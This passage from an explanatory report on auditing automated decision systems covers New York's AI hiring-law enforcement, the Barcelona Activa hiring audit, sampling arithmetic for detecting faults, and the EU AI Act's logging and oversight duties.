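The city did not do much better at finding violations. In a December 2025 review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DCWP had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases.

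DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a Comptroller newsletter republished by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The law was therefore least effective against the employers that disclosed the least. The city has since promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

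### Which access answers which question?

An audit of the tool alone can also miss how people use it. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas carries out such audits, examined hiring at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An analyst there turns an employer's requirements into search terms, enters them in a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist.

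The auditors had about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. Women and men did equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs the agency shortlisted women at 0.786 times the rate for men. An overall average can hide such a gap. Suppose the agency shortlists 16% of women and 13% of men for low-paid jobs, and 11% of women and 14% of men for mid-salary ones. If the candidates of each sex are split evenly between the two kinds of job, both sexes have an overall rate of 13.5%.

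The records could not show whether the difference came from the platform, the analysts or the candidates' qualifications. TalentClue's vendor withheld the platform's ranking method and any fairness tests from the agency and the auditors. Nobody had recorded which profiles the platform left out, what search terms the analysts used or why they rejected candidates. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience.

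What an auditor can find out depends on the access they have:

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, with permission to submit test cases | Does changing one fact, such as nationality, change the score? | How often real people are affected |
| Records of real cases and later outcomes | How often is the system wrong, for whom, and do staff follow it? | Which step caused the errors |
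| Training data and development records | What did developers train it to predict, and whom did the data leave out? | How staff use it now |
| Internals, such as code and weights | Does the program apply the rule it is supposed to? | Whether that rule serves its purpose |

More technical access is not always better. BOSCO's code could show whether the program followed the law, but finding the bias in the American care software required patients' health records.

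### How many cases should an auditor check?

Suppose a fault affects 1% of decisions and an auditor picks cases at random. Each case has a 99% chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that *n* cases all miss it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once, the auditor needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 cases. This is a manageable number, and it hardly depends on whether the system has made ten thousand decisions or ten million.

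However, the auditor must be able to recognise the fault. An auditor who notices it only half the time needs 598 cases, and one who can't recognise it at all won't find it in a sample of any size. An auditor who compared Robodebt's letters with the software's calculations would have found that they matched, because the fault was in the method. Finding the fault required payslips or someone who knew the law.

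Faults confined to a small group are also harder to detect. If a fault affects 1% of decisions about a group that makes up a tenth of all cases, it appears in only one case in 1,000, and the auditor would need 2,995 random cases. Sampling 299 cases from that group alone would be enough, but the auditor would have to suspect a problem there and know who belonged to the group.

A faulty system can produce a sample with no errors. A sample of 299 decisions has about a 22% chance of missing a fault that affects 0.5% of decisions, even though such a fault would harm 5,000 people in a million. The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after the harm, and that errors may go uncorrected for people whose cases are not sampled. It recommends checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

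### Logs and the EU AI Act

An auditor can check past decisions only if someone has kept records of them. A useful log would include the data as it stood at the time, the model's version and output, the reviewer's decision and, where possible, what happened later. The version matters because a vendor may have replaced the model since the decision.

American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in administrative decisions, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. If that standard were as loose as New York City's, courts could defer to agencies whose audits reveal little.

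The EU's AI Act makes some record-keeping compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits:

- The system must automatically log events throughout its life. Vendors and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Vendors must give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and explain how to interpret its output.
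- Vendors must design the system so that people can oversee it and disregard or reverse its output. Deployers must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Galdón-Clavell reports that the date for high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027 after the EU agreed a simplification package in May 2026. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well the duties work.

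The duties address several of the failures in Poland and Barcelona, but they leave gaps. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for certain biometric systems, so a lender could perhaps comply without recording whether its loan officers overruled the score, which would make the override rate impossible to calculate. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, given that CK waited more than five years for the EU court's ruling on her credit assessment. Other laws may require deployers to keep logs longer, and deployers can also choose to.

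Some automated systems may fall outside the Act. According to Peljto and colleagues, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines give logistic regression, the method behind NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score, as an example of what is not AI. They also cite a concern that the Act's definition of AI could exclude software that applies fixed rules. If so, the Act's logging duties might not apply to a European version of Robodebt.

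The Act is broader than Article 22C in one respect. It gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a significant decision, even when a human made the decision based on the system's output. A family whose housing officer merely agreed with the software could use this right without first proving that the officer's review was a formality.

The table below matches each hidden fact to the measures most likely to reveal it:

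| Hidden fact | Measure | Who can see it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Public register or notice to the people affected | The public | A duty to report, and someone who looks for missing entries |
| Inputs | Case logs and source documents | Reviewers, auditors and, on request, the person concerned | Keeping the data as it stood at the time |
| Target | Development records and training data | Auditors and regulators | The vendor's cooperation or a legal power to demand them |
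| Decision rule and threshold | Code inspection or paired test cases; explanations for single decisions | Auditors, and the person concerned in part | Explanations that match the system |
| Performance | Audit of random cases and later outcomes | Deployers, auditors and regulators | Enough cases, and an independent way to recognise errors |
| Actual use | Logs of overrides, planted errors and interviews with staff | Managers and auditors | A record of the system's advice before the human decided |
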